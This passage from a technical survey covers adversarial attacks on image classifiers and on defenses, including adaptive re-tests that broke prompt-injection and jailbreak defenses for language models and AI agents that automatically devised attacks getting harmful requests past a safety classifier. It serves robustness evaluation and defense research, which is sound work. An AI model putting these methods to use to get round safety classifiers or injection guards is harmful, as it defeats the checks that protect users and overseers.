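The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. On a 224-by-224 image, the first ones are 50 pixels wide and cover 5% of the area. The attack halves the area after 10, 50 and 200 queries and at five later points, and by query 8,000 of a possible 10,000 the squares are 3 pixels wide. Except for values close to black or white, every pixel always differs from the original by the maximum the threat model allows, so the search uses no queries on smaller changes.

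The square shape suits convolutional networks, whose first layer slides small square filters across the image. A filter responds most strongly when the change fills its whole window. If the attack may alter 36 pixels and the filter is 3 by 3, a 6-by-6 square fills the window at 16 positions, a 3-by-12 strip at 10, and a 2-by-18 strip at none. On ResNet-50, an ImageNet network, Andriushchenko and colleagues needed an average of 73 queries with squares and 401 with scattered pixels whose signs were independent. Starting from stripes instead of random noise reduced the median from 26 queries to 11. Against VGG-16, an older network, the median was one query, so the stripes alone were enough for at least half of the images.

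Those networks had no defense, and the budget of 0.05 is nearly 13/255, about three times the usual budget for ImageNet. The average query counts include only successful attacks. Still, Square Attack failed on at most 0.3% of the images in these L∞ tests and used a tiny fraction of the queries needed to compute one exact gradient.

### Attacks that see only the label

A decision-based attack gets one label per query. If the classifier still gives the right answer after a small change, the attacker doesn't know whether the change helped. Labels are informative only at the decision boundary, where a tiny step can change the answer. These attacks therefore begin with an image the classifier already gets wrong and move along the boundary towards the original image.

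Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) presented in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, starts from random noise or, if the attack is targeted, from a picture of the target class. At each step it moves a short way sideways in a random direction, staying the same distance from the original image, and then takes a smaller step towards the original. If the classifier is still wrong, the attack keeps the new image; otherwise it returns to the previous one. It also adjusts the size of the sideways step so that roughly half of these steps still fool the classifier, a sign that the decision boundary is nearly flat at that scale. On ResNet-50 the changes to the images were smaller than those from Carlini and Wagner's attack and only slightly larger than DeepFool's. But Boundary Attack used about 1.2 million queries per image, while DeepFool needed 7 forward and 37 backward passes.

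Boundary Attack wastes every query that lands on the wrong side of the line. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, found a use for them. Their attack repeats three operations:

- **Search for the boundary.** Binary search on the line between the misclassified image and the original finds a point just on the misclassified side.
- **Estimate a direction.** From that point, the attack tries at least 100 tiny random changes. It counts each one as +1 if the classifier is wrong and −1 if it is right, multiplies the change by that number, and averages. The average points away from the region where the classifier is right.
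- **Jump.** The attack moves along the estimated direction, halving the step until the classifier is wrong at the new point, and then searches for the boundary again.

The two-pixel image from the previous section shows how quickly this can work. Suppose the attack starts from a = 0.1, b = −0.3, where the margin is −0.52. Binary search finds the boundary at a = 0.062, b = −0.185, a distance of 0.195 from the original. If the estimated direction is accurate, a jump of the same length lands at a = 0.255, b = −0.207, deep inside the misclassified region. The next search returns to the boundary at a = 0.086, b = −0.069, a distance of 0.110 from the original. The nearest point on the boundary is 0.107 away, so one round has removed nearly all of the excess distance.

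Real images take longer. These are median L2 distances for 100 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50:

| Queries | Boundary Attack, any wrong class | HopSkipJump, any wrong class | Boundary Attack, targeted | HopSkipJump, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.86 | 9.75 | 87.49 | 71.99 |
| 5,000 | 31.95 | 2.30 | 82.91 | 38.79 |
| 20,000 | 2.71 | 0.84 | 40.92 | 10.95 |

A distance of 0.84 is equivalent to changing every value by about half a step on the 255-step scale, which is too little to see. The targeted attack's changes are still far from invisible after 20,000 queries. A tester who stopped at 1,000 would get a very different impression of the same network, so a black-box success rate means little without the number of queries. Later attacks have reduced the number of queries needed further. *ADBA* (2024) reports beating four leading decision-based attacks on six ImageNet models.

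Deployed services can limit queries. In 2019 Google's image service accepted 1,800 requests a minute, so 1.2 million queries would take 11 hours. A service can also look for the long runs of nearly identical images that these attacks produce. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes a defense that examines the history of queries and stops the existing attacks. An attacker who knows about this defense can disguise her queries, for example by varying the brightness of the images. The disguise need not weaken the attack, since one score-free attack worked better with brightness changes than with the random noise it had used before.

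### Examples built on another model

A transfer attack needs no queries during the search because the search runs entirely on the attacker's own model, as in the attack on PDF detectors with a substitute trained on 100 files. Chen, Zhang and colleagues mention that such attacks may work because networks generalize strongly and behave almost linearly over short distances. Two networks that have learned the same task may then have similar gradients.

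For linear classifiers, it is easy to calculate how similar the substitute and target must be for an attack to transfer. Suppose the target is the classifier with 3,072 weights of ±0.01, and the substitute's weights have the same sign as the target's for a share q of the pixel values. The change that most reduces the substitute's margin then reduces the target's margin by (2q − 1) × 0.96. To eliminate a margin of 0.5, the signs must agree on at least 76% of the values. A rather poor copy is therefore enough, but below 76% the attack fails on every image with this margin, however well it works on the substitute.

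Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared more than 100 transfer attacks under common settings. They built the examples on ResNet-50 with an L∞ budget of 16/255, four times the usual one for ImageNet, and tried them on other networks. The table gives the share of 1,000 images that each network got wrong:

| Attack | ResNet-50 (substitute) | VGG-16 | ViT, a transformer | Adversarially trained network |
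|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% | 40.0% |
| I-FGSM (FGSM in ten small steps) | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% | 39.7% |
| I-FGSM with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% | 40.6% |
| Momentum and gradients from nearby points | 99.6% | 70.8% | 31.9% | 41.9% |
| GRA, a later method | 97.5% | 84.6% | 46.3% | 49.7% |

Taking ten steps instead of one doubles the success rate on the substitute, ResNet-50, and lowers it on the other networks. The extra steps seem to exploit details of ResNet-50 that other networks don't share. Momentum, a running average of the gradients from earlier steps, smooths out some of those details, and so does averaging over nearby images. Architecture also matters, since every attack does much worse on the transformer than on VGG-16, which is convolutional like the substitute. Targeted examples transfer less often than untargeted ones, because the attacked network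 has to make the same mistake as the substitute, not just any mistake.

The figures for the adversarially trained network barely differ across the first four attacks. The metric counts every misclassified image, so that 40% probably includes many images that the network gets wrong without any attack. Wang and colleagues also found that some newer methods perform worse than older ones under equal settings, which suggests that the inventors of the newer methods had compared them with weak baselines.

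Most transfer experiments build their examples on undefended networks. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the attacker could choose a defended substitute instead. This made the expected loss of accuracy 3.73 times as large on CIFAR-10 (a difference of 12.58 percentage points) and 2.15 times as large on ImageNet (4.22 points). A low transfer rate may therefore mean only that the tester picked the wrong substitute.

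### Patches, rotations, words and programs

An attacker who can't control every pixel a camera records can still put a printed sticker on an object. A patch attack changes only a small area of the image, but it can change the pixels there by any amount. The pattern has to work from different distances and angles and in different light, so the attacker usually optimizes it over many randomly varied pictures. One design for traffic signs puts a small pattern that works at short range inside a larger one that works at long range.

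Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes most of its pixels, often by far more than 8/255, but a person would still easily recognize what it shows. Because rotations and shifts involve only a few numbers, the tester can try nearly all of them. Testing every whole-degree rotation up to 30° each way, combined with shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction, takes 61 × 7 × 7 = 2,989 queries. The classifier could still misclassify the image at an angle between two of those tested.

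Text can't be changed by a small amount such as 8/255, as pixel values can. A common attack deletes each word in turn to see which ones most affect the classifier's score, then tries synonyms for those words. A 20-word sentence with five synonyms for each word has 6²⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁵, possible versions. Testing the words one at a time takes about 120 queries, but it can miss substitutions that work only in combination. The tester must also check that the sentence keeps its meaning, because no norm measures that.

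Because altered malware still has to work, attackers use edits that don't change its behavior, such as appending bytes that the computer never executes, filling unused gaps in the file, or copying in text from harmless programs. Copying in harmless text resembles the "good word" attack on spam filters, which Tekeste and colleagues trace to Lowd and Meek. Running the edited file in an isolated environment shows whether it still works. An evaluation that skips this step may count broken files as successful attacks.

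When an attack has no norm limit, people can judge whether its images look real. *SCOOTER* (2025) provides a framework for such studies. In one of its tests, even an attack designed to transfer well while changing each image as little as possible did not produce images that passed as statistically equivalent to real ones.

### Academic attacks on production cars

Traffic signs are the best-known target of physical attacks. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs consistently fooled the recognition system of a commercial car in real driving. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a study for the NDSS 2025 security conference, tested how general such results are. The researchers reproduced three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from the recognition system. They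 built each attack on two substitute models and tested it on four production vehicles from the 2023 and 2024 model years. Two of the cars recognized stop signs and three recognized speed limits, giving 30 combinations of attack, substitute, car and sign. The researchers drove past each sign three times, at 5 mph on the roof of a parking garage.

Of the 30 combinations, 28 never worked and two worked every time, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% for transfer between models. Both successful combinations involved the stop sign and the same car. One of the attacks that hid the sign in all three runs had a transfer rate of 18.9% in its original paper, while the attack with the highest published rate, 89.8%, failed on every car.

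Wang, Xie and colleagues explain much of the gap by what they call spatial memorization. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign's message or kept it up until they had passed. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment of the approach, because a single detection is enough for the car to remember the sign. If the approach consists of m moments and the attack succeeds in each with probability f, independently of the others, then

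success in hiding a sign = fᵐ

success in making a false sign appear = 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

With f = 50% and m = 5, the rates are 3.1% and 96.9%. Earlier papers averaged over the video frames and would have given 50% for both.

The effect is large even for white-box attacks. One of the three hid a stop sign from an academic detector in 56.8% of frames on average, nearly always beyond 20 meters but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 meters. For a car that needs one second to memorize a sign and approaches at 25 mph, the formula gives a success rate of about 10.5%. If half a second is enough, the rate falls to 1.1%. Wang and colleagues get an average of 6.6% over several speeds and memorization times. The formula may exaggerate the drop, because an attack that works at one moment is probably more likely to work at the next.

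Memorization can't be the whole explanation. The one car that didn't memorize signs resisted all six attacks tried on it, and the car that two attacks fooled did memorize them. The slow test speed also gave the cars more time to detect each sign than they would have on a road, which made it harder to hide a sign. And three runs are few, because an attack that works half the time fails all three in one case out of eight.

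The 6.67% figure is an average over attacks, cars and signs, which makes it useful for judging how far the published results generalize. But an attacker who knew which sticker worked on which car would have succeeded in every run. Nobody in this study adapted an attack to a particular car.

### When the black-box attack does better

Anyone with full access to a model can also run every black-box attack on it. So if a black-box attack makes the model misclassify more images than a white-box attack does within the same budget, the white-box attack has missed adversarial examples, and the robust accuracy measured with it is too high.

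Andriushchenko and colleagues found a striking case in a network for handwritten digits that Madry's group had trained to resist L∞ changes. Under L2 budgets, its robust accuracy depended heavily on the attack:

| L2 budget | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 100 starts | Square Attack, 1 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 79.6% | 59.8% | 16.7% |
| 2.5 | 69.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% |
| 3.0 | 57.6% | 12.7% | 0.6% |

The network masks its gradients under this norm, which hinders PGD but not Square Attack. Another defense, clean logit pairing, seemed to protect 62.4% of digits from PGD. PGD needed 10,000 restarts to lower that figure to 4.1%, whereas one run of Square Attack lowered it to 6.1%.

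An attack that uses only the classifier's predicted labels can reveal the same fault. Defensive distillation, a training method that makes a network's probabilities extremely close to 0 or 1, had cut the success rate of gradient attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. Brendel and colleagues ran Boundary Attack, a label-only attack, on a distilled digit-recognition network and found adversarial examples almost as close to the originals as those for an ordinary network.

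Black-box attacks can also be badly matched to the perturbations being tested. On the network in the table, SignHunter left robust accuracy at 95.9% for an L2 budget of 2.0. It tries only the corners of a box that fits inside the permitted L2 region, and most of the adversarial examples were elsewhere in that region.

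## Published defenses tested again by attackers who know them

Most published robustness figures come from the people who designed the defense. When someone else attacks the same defense with the same perturbation budget, the difference between the two results shows how far the first could be trusted. The second attacker normally studies the defense and builds an attack to beat it, which is called an adaptive attack. Such re-tests go back at least to 2017, when Carlini and Wagner evaded ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes the years since as a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defenses and adaptive attacks break them.

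### How defenses lose their gradients

Many of these defenses got good results because of gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) classifies the causes of this masking and gives a general method for overcoming each.

The simplest cause is a step in the defense with no useful gradient. Suppose a defense rounds each pixel value to the nearest tenth before classifying an image. For an image with only one pixel, let the margin be 4 × (0.57 − r), where r is the rounded value. At a pixel value of 0.54, r is 0.5 and the margin is 0.28. Raising the pixel to 0.541 doesn't change the margin, so the computed gradient is zero and PGD stays where it is. But at 0.56, r is 0.6 and the margin is −0.12, so PGD misses an adversarial example only 0.02 away.

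Athalye and colleagues address this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the defense unchanged to get the scores, but when it computes the gradient, it replaces the step that has no useful gradient with a smooth stand-in. Rounding barely changes a value, so the stand-in can return its input unchanged, which gives a slope of 1. The estimated slope of the margin is then −4, and the attack raises the pixel. Each estimate is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. The attack must still use the real rounding to compute the scores, because attacks that used the stand-in there too were many times weaker or didn't work at all.

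BPDA also helps against defenses that clean up every image with a long optimization loop. The gradient exists, but it shrinks to nothing or explodes as it passes back through the loop. Alternatively, the attacker can search only among images that the loop would leave unchanged.

Randomness is another cause. Some defenses resize each image at random or switch off random parts of the network, so a step that helps against one random draw may do nothing against the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many draws before each step. Suppose the slope for one pixel averages 1 but varies between draws with a standard deviation of 3. If the variation is normally distributed, a single draw gives the right sign about 63% of the time, and an average of 40 draws gives it about 98% of the time. The designers of one random-resizing defense had called an attack over a larger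 set of random choices "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack, and the defense's accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

Cross-entropy is a poor loss for attacking a network with saturated scores, because it is almost flat there. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined a network whose highest score was usually near 0 while the others were near −200. Dividing the scores by a large constant only reduced robust accuracy from 24% to 18%. The network picks the class whose target point is closest to the image's internal features, so another attack minimized the distance to a wrong class's target point. This reduced accuracy to below 0.5%.

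An attack can fail even with a usable gradient if its loss measures the wrong thing. One defense gave each class its own detector and chose the class with the highest detector score. Its designers tested it with an attack that raised the highest score among the wrong classes. If the correct class scores 5 and a wrong one scores 3, adding 4 to both raises this loss from 3 to 7 but leaves the answer correct. Tramèr and colleagues instead raised the wrong class's score relative to the correct class's, targeting each wrong class in turn, and robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%.

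### Warning signs

Evaluators can often tell from the published results that a search has failed. Athalye and colleagues list five signs:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change succeeds less than 100% of the time.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
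- A much larger budget barely raises the success rate.

Some reported results are clearly impossible. One defense, which combined several networks through an error-correcting code, had a reported accuracy of nearly 40% on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 0.5. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, that budget lets an attacker turn every photograph into the same uniform gray. The classifier can give the gray image only one label, so with ten equally common classes it can be right on at most 10% of the photographs. Its designers had presented the accuracy curve that included this result as evidence that they were not masking gradients. Another defense had a reported accuracy of more than 75% on handwritten digits with 55 altered pixels, although altering 25 is enough to make people read a different digit.

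Tramèr and colleagues add some subtler signs of a weak evaluation. An attack meant to account for the defense should do clearly better than one that ignores it. A long list of attacks is weaker evidence of robustness if most are variants of PGD, because they tend to fail on the same defenses. If accuracy keeps falling as the tester adds steps or restarts, the search hasn't converged.

The absence of these signs is weak evidence that a defense is robust. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, complain that researchers had begun to accept a defense as robust if it showed none of the five. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the list might not cover every case.

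### The re-tests of 2018 and 2020

Athalye and colleagues re-tested the defenses in the nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the defenses relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The two that held up were adversarial training and a close variant of it. The variant's designers had claimed only 16% accuracy at half the usual budget because they had already run a strong attack, and the re-test found 15%.

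Two years later nearly every new defense came with an adaptive evaluation, up from about a third in 2018. Tramèr and colleagues chose 13 defenses from leading conferences and substantially weakened all of them. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones in the original papers. The table gives some results from both studies, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of about 8/255 unless stated:

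| Defense | Re-test | Robust accuracy first reported | Robust accuracy found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse encoding of pixel values, with adversarial training | 2018 | 80% | 30% |
| Cleaning images with a generative model | 2018 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | 2018 | 32.8% | 0% |
| Keeping only the largest activations, with adversarial training | 2020 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting code over several networks | 2020 | 57% | under 5% |
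| Diverse group of networks (budget 0.01) | 2020 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixing each image with others | 2020 | about 57% | 43.9% |
| Deleting and reconstructing pixels, with adversarial training | 2020 | about 50% | 32% |

Breaking the diverse group of networks took little more than longer and repeated attacks. The group's designers had run PGD for ten steps. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%, and increasing the number of steps reduced it to 20% at 50 steps and 10% at 250. Running the attack three times on each image reduced it to 7%. Tramèr and colleagues then switched to an attack that, like Boundary Attack, works inward along the decision boundary. Repeating this attack reduced accuracy to zero.

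Several defenses made networks less robust. In the 2018 comparison, adversarial training alone kept about 50% accuracy under attack, but only 30% after the designers added the coarse pixel encoding, because the network had trained against a weak attack and never learned to resist stronger ones. Tramèr and colleagues found the same effect in the defenses that keep only the largest activations or reconstruct deleted pixels. Mixing images did not reduce robustness but barely improved it, since the same network without it had 42.5% robust accuracy.

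The new accuracy figures also come from attacks, so the true values may be even lower. For the defense with a detector for each class, Tramèr and colleagues doubled the number of steps to 200 and used ten restarts, and accuracy fell by only one more point. They take this and the defense's simplicity as reason to believe that 37% is close to the true value, but concede that no experiment can prove it.

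### A defense that gives the attack what it wants

AutoAttack made these evaluations more consistent, but its objective is fixed, so a defense can be built around it. In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied a defense that gives each real class a "dummy" partner. The classifier is trained to label clean pictures of cats "cat" and adversarially altered ones "dummy cat". In use, it reports both as "cat".

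AutoAttack tries to push the correct class's score below the highest of all the others. Suppose a cat picture scores 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 2 for "dummy cat", and that an attack changes these to 1, 3 and 6. By AutoAttack's measure, the margin has gone from 2 to −5, a resounding success. But the classifier still answers "cat". A successful attack has to get some other class above both "cat" and "dummy cat", so the margin that matters is

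max(z_cat, z_dummy cat) − (highest score of any other class)

which is 6 − 3 = 3. The search has moved the picture further from a real mistake.

Yu and colleagues wrote a loss that lowers both scores together, with more weight on whichever is higher at the time. They tested three networks for each of two datasets, where each network combined dummy classes with a different version of adversarial training. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes:

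| Version of adversarial training | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-10, new attack | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 58.61% | 29.52% | 25.20% | 10.55% |
| MART | 50.18% | 39.83% | 27.44% | 17.33% |
| Consistency | 57.18% | 31.32% | 25.66% | 14.21% |

On the first CIFAR-10 network, the new attack needed at most three steps to beat the result AutoAttack reaches after about 4,900. The network is probably less robust than one with the same architecture and plain adversarial training, which scored more than 40% in Tramèr and colleagues' tests. An attack with Carlini and Wagner's loss left the network 73.03% accurate, while PGD with the usual loss left it 62.71%. That gap was unusual, because the two losses normally give results within a few points of each other, and Tramèr and colleagues had treated a large gap between them as a reason to look closer.

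### Twelve defenses for language models

Researchers who defend language models have mostly gone back to testing with fixed attacks. Their defenses try to stop jailbreaks, in which the user gets a model to produce harmful content, and prompt injections, in which a third party's text gets the model to act against the user. A common test runs a list of old attack texts against the new defense and counts how many still work.

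Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, re-tested 12 such defenses, most of which had first reported success rates near zero. They used four kinds of attack: gradient methods, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search in which a language model suggests changes, and human attackers. For each defense, they chose the automated attack that seemed most likely to work, did not tightly limit computation, and checked the successes by hand.

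| Kind of defense | Defense | Attack success rate in the re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| Separate classifier that flags attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check that attackers don't know about | MELON | 95% |
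| | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every case |

Meta SecAlign's designers had reported a 2% attack success rate on the benchmark where Nasr and colleagues reached 96%. Rates can't be compared across defenses, because Nasr and colleagues kept each paper's own test where they could. Against MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about the hidden check and 95% with a full description of it, a rare measurement of how much knowing a defense helps an attacker.

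More than 500 people also took part in an online contest against some of the defenses. On a selected set of scenarios, they succeeded in 100% and the automated search succeeded in 69%. The 100% means that at least one person broke each scenario. It doesn't measure any one person's chance of success, but it is the more relevant figure for a defender who expects many attackers.

Testing habits have been slow to change. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026) reviews three recent defenses for AI agents that browse the web. It found that one had faced adaptive attacks, but only in text. Another had faced a single fixed instruction aimed at its guard, and the third had not faced any attack tailored to it. The paper also cites a study that bypassed all eight prompt-injection defenses it examined.

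### What share of defenses would fail

Together, the studies of 2018, 2020 and 2025 broke 32 of 34 defenses, at least in part. These defenses were not a random sample, so 94% can't be taken as the chance that a new defense will fail. The 2018 sample was the least selective, since it covered every paper of its kind at one conference, but it left out defenses with proofs. Tramèr and colleagues didn't drop any defense after seeing the results, but they had chosen defenses to illustrate different ideas, and when two seemed likely to fail in the same way, they took only one. That favors unusual designs, because adversarial training has dozens of variants and a sample chosen for variety will include only one or two of them.

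A re-test also needs code that runs. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) started with 1,652 papers that seemed to propose defenses and narrowed them to 211 clear and varied cases with public code. They spent several hours on each and could reproduce only 46. They also count more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later analysis had shown to be ineffective. This is about 2% of the 1,652, so most published defenses have probably never been independently re-tested.

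Selection starts even earlier, with publication. For example, 100 new defenses might all have a true robust accuracy of 45%, which their designers honestly overestimate by 0 to 30 points, spread evenly, depending on how good their attacks are. If reviewers accept only results above 60%, every published figure will be at least 15 points too high, and the average error will be 22.5 points instead of 15.

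*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) reports milder results from a program that assembles an attack for each defense from reusable parts. On ten of the 24 defenses tested, the program found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and it did about as well or somewhat better on the other 14.

Later attacks have only modestly lowered the measured accuracy of adversarially trained networks. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy under attack for the network from Madry's group in 2018, about three points above its current leaderboard figure, and the best recent networks lost less than a point to the Constraint Relaxation attack. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* points out that adversarial training scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy on clean images and doesn't carry over to other threat models. Talluri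 also cites a 2025 study in which TRADES, a popular variant, masked gradients under certain training settings. Still, given this record, an AutoAttack result for a plain adversarially trained network is probably within a few points of the result under the next attack. The published figure for a new mechanism that only its designers have attacked is very weak evidence about the worst case.

### Attacks designed by AI agents

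Re-tests used to be rare because each one took an expert's time. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Five years later, *AutoAdvExBench* gave language-model agents the paper and code for each defense and asked for working adversarial examples. In the first version, the best agent broke 21% of the real defenses, and another broke 75% of a set rewritten as teaching exercises. The conference version, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), reports 37% and 87% for several agents combined. Today's models would very likely do better than those of 2025.

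In 2026 agents began to improve the attack algorithms themselves. *Claudini* (2026) describes a loop in which an agent reads a library of more than 30 published attacks and their results, writes a new variant, tests it under a fixed computing budget, and tries again. One target was an open model from OpenAI that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The agent developed its attacks on one harmful request, and the researchers then tested them on 40 others. The best published attack got 19 of the 40 past the classifier (47.5%), and the best new one got 32 (80%). The new attacks also reached a 100% success rate against a large version of Meta SecAlign, even though the agent had developed them on unrelated models. The best earlier method reached 82% after automatic tuning.

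The same approach works on complete AI agents. *Agent Hacks Agents* (July 2026) reports an average success rate of 47.0% for attacks discovered by an AI system acting as a researcher, compared with 32.8% for the strongest search method. The AI researcher ran on different language models from the search methods, which may explain part of the difference.

Most of the gains in *Claudini* came from recombining and tuning published attacks. New ideas were rare, and the agents did much worse without the library. The components of an 80% attack on the safety classifier were therefore already public when the best known rate was 47.5%, so that rate was below the maximum even when it was measured. *Claudini* proposes this kind of automated search as the minimum standard for testing a defense. This would catch such cases earlier but still leave the maximum unknown. Two independent runs against the safety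 classifier produced very different algorithms, with success rates of 75% and 80%, and a third run might well have found something better.

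## From counted attempts to an upper bound

When one fixed procedure attacks one fixed classifier repeatedly, the number of successes can be used to calculate an upper confidence bound on the procedure's success rate. This is a value computed from the sample that is at least the true rate in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. The bound applies only to that procedure, so a better search could still succeed more often, even if every counted attempt failed.

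### The binomial model

Suppose that every attempt succeeds with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others. The number of successes K in n attempts then has a binomial distribution, and the chance of k or fewer successes is

P(K ≤ k) = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i attempts out of n. This chance falls as p rises. The Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934, is the value of p at which it has fallen to α, the risk of error that the tester accepts. With any higher success rate, a count this low would turn up less than α of the time. For 3 successes in 300 attempts and α = 5%, the observed rate is 1% and the bound is 2.6%.

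If no attempt succeeds, the sum has only one term, (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting it equal to α gives

p = 1 − α^(1/n)

If none of n attempts succeeds, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is about ln(20)/n, or roughly 3/n. To claim a rate of at most 1% at this confidence level, a tester needs 299 attempts with no successes, 473 with one, or 628 with two. A claim of at most 0.1% requires 2,995 attempts with no successes.

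The 95% confidence level describes how reliable the method is. If the true success rate is above 1%, fewer than one in twenty tests of 299 attempts will end without a success. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that this classifier's rate is below 1%. That probability would also depend on how plausible a high rate was before the test.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply the two-sided version of the interval to counts of harmful answers from language models. This version allows a 2.5% risk of error at each end. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 give an interval from 0.048% to 0.18%, so the upper end is nearly four times the lower one.

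### Many tries at the same request

An attack with a 0.1% chance of success on each independent try has a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries. To limit that overall chance to 1%, a defender needs a success rate per try of about 0.001%. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about 298,000 attempts without a success.

These figures are based on the assumption that every request is equally likely to get through. But two systems could both fail on 1% of first attempts, one because every request has a 1% chance of getting through on each try, and the other because 1% of requests always get through and the rest never do.

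| Tries at the same request | Every request has a 1% chance | 1% of requests always work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 1% |

Testing each request once can't distinguish these systems. An attacker who keeps trying for one particular answer will almost certainly get it from the first system, but has a 99% chance of never getting it from the second. If any answer will do, she can switch to a new request each time, and her chances are then the same with both systems.

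Real language models lie between these extremes. Angell and colleagues tested five models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always output its most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it sampled words at random according to their probabilities, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests within 10,000 tries. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

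Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tried to predict this growth from a small test. They assume that the requests' success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. If S(n) is the share of requests that an attack has broken after n tries each, then for large n and N

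S(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − S(n)) · (n/N)ᵃ

The parameter a is small when many requests have a success probability close to zero, and the success rate then rises slowly with more tries. For example, suppose an attack breaks 60% of requests in 100 tries and a is 0.4. Increasing the number of tries to 1,000 multiplies the unbroken 40% by 0.1^0.4 ≈ 0.4. That leaves 16% unbroken, so the attack breaks 84%.

Feng and colleagues tested the formula on 159 harmful requests with three attacks, two models and two automatic graders. They used 100 tries per request to predict the attack success rate after 1,000 tries, and the predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. Calculating each request's chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries directly from its observed success rate gave an average error of 12.04 points, because this method assigns zero chance to any request with no successes in the first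 100 tries. Nine of the formula's twelve predictions were too low, the worst by 6 points, so they are good estimates but not upper bounds.

The ranking of attacks also changed with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly changes letters and capitalization succeeded less often on the first try than one that uses a trained model to write additions to the prompt. By the fifteenth try it was ahead, and after 1,000 tries it had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for the other attack.

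### How the assumptions fail

The binomial model is valid only if attempts are independent, but testers often produce attempts by varying a few templates. Suppose that 300 attempts consist of 30 templates with ten variants each, and that the variants of a template always succeed or fail together. The test then contains only 30 independent results, and if none succeeds, the bound is 9.5%, not the 1.0% that the formula gives with n = 300. When the variants are only partly alike, the correct bound lies between these two figures, and the tester has to estimate how strongly the variants' results are correlated.

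Stopping when the result looks good also invalidates the bound. Suppose the true rate is exactly 1% and a tester hopes to report that it is lower. If she fixes the number of attempts at 299 in advance, she will make the false claim in 5% of tests. If she instead stops at 299 when nothing has succeeded, but continues to 473 attempts after one success and to 628 after two, her chance of making the false claim rises to 9.3%, even though each stopping point is valid on its own. If she keeps adding stopping points, the chance approaches 100%.

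A confidence sequence repairs this with bounds that hold at every sample size at once. One way to build it is with a running score. To test whether the rate is below 1%, start the score at 1, multiply it by 0.999/0.99 after every attempt that fails, and multiply it by 0.1 after every success. If the true rate is 1%, the expected score stays the same from one attempt to the next, since

0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1

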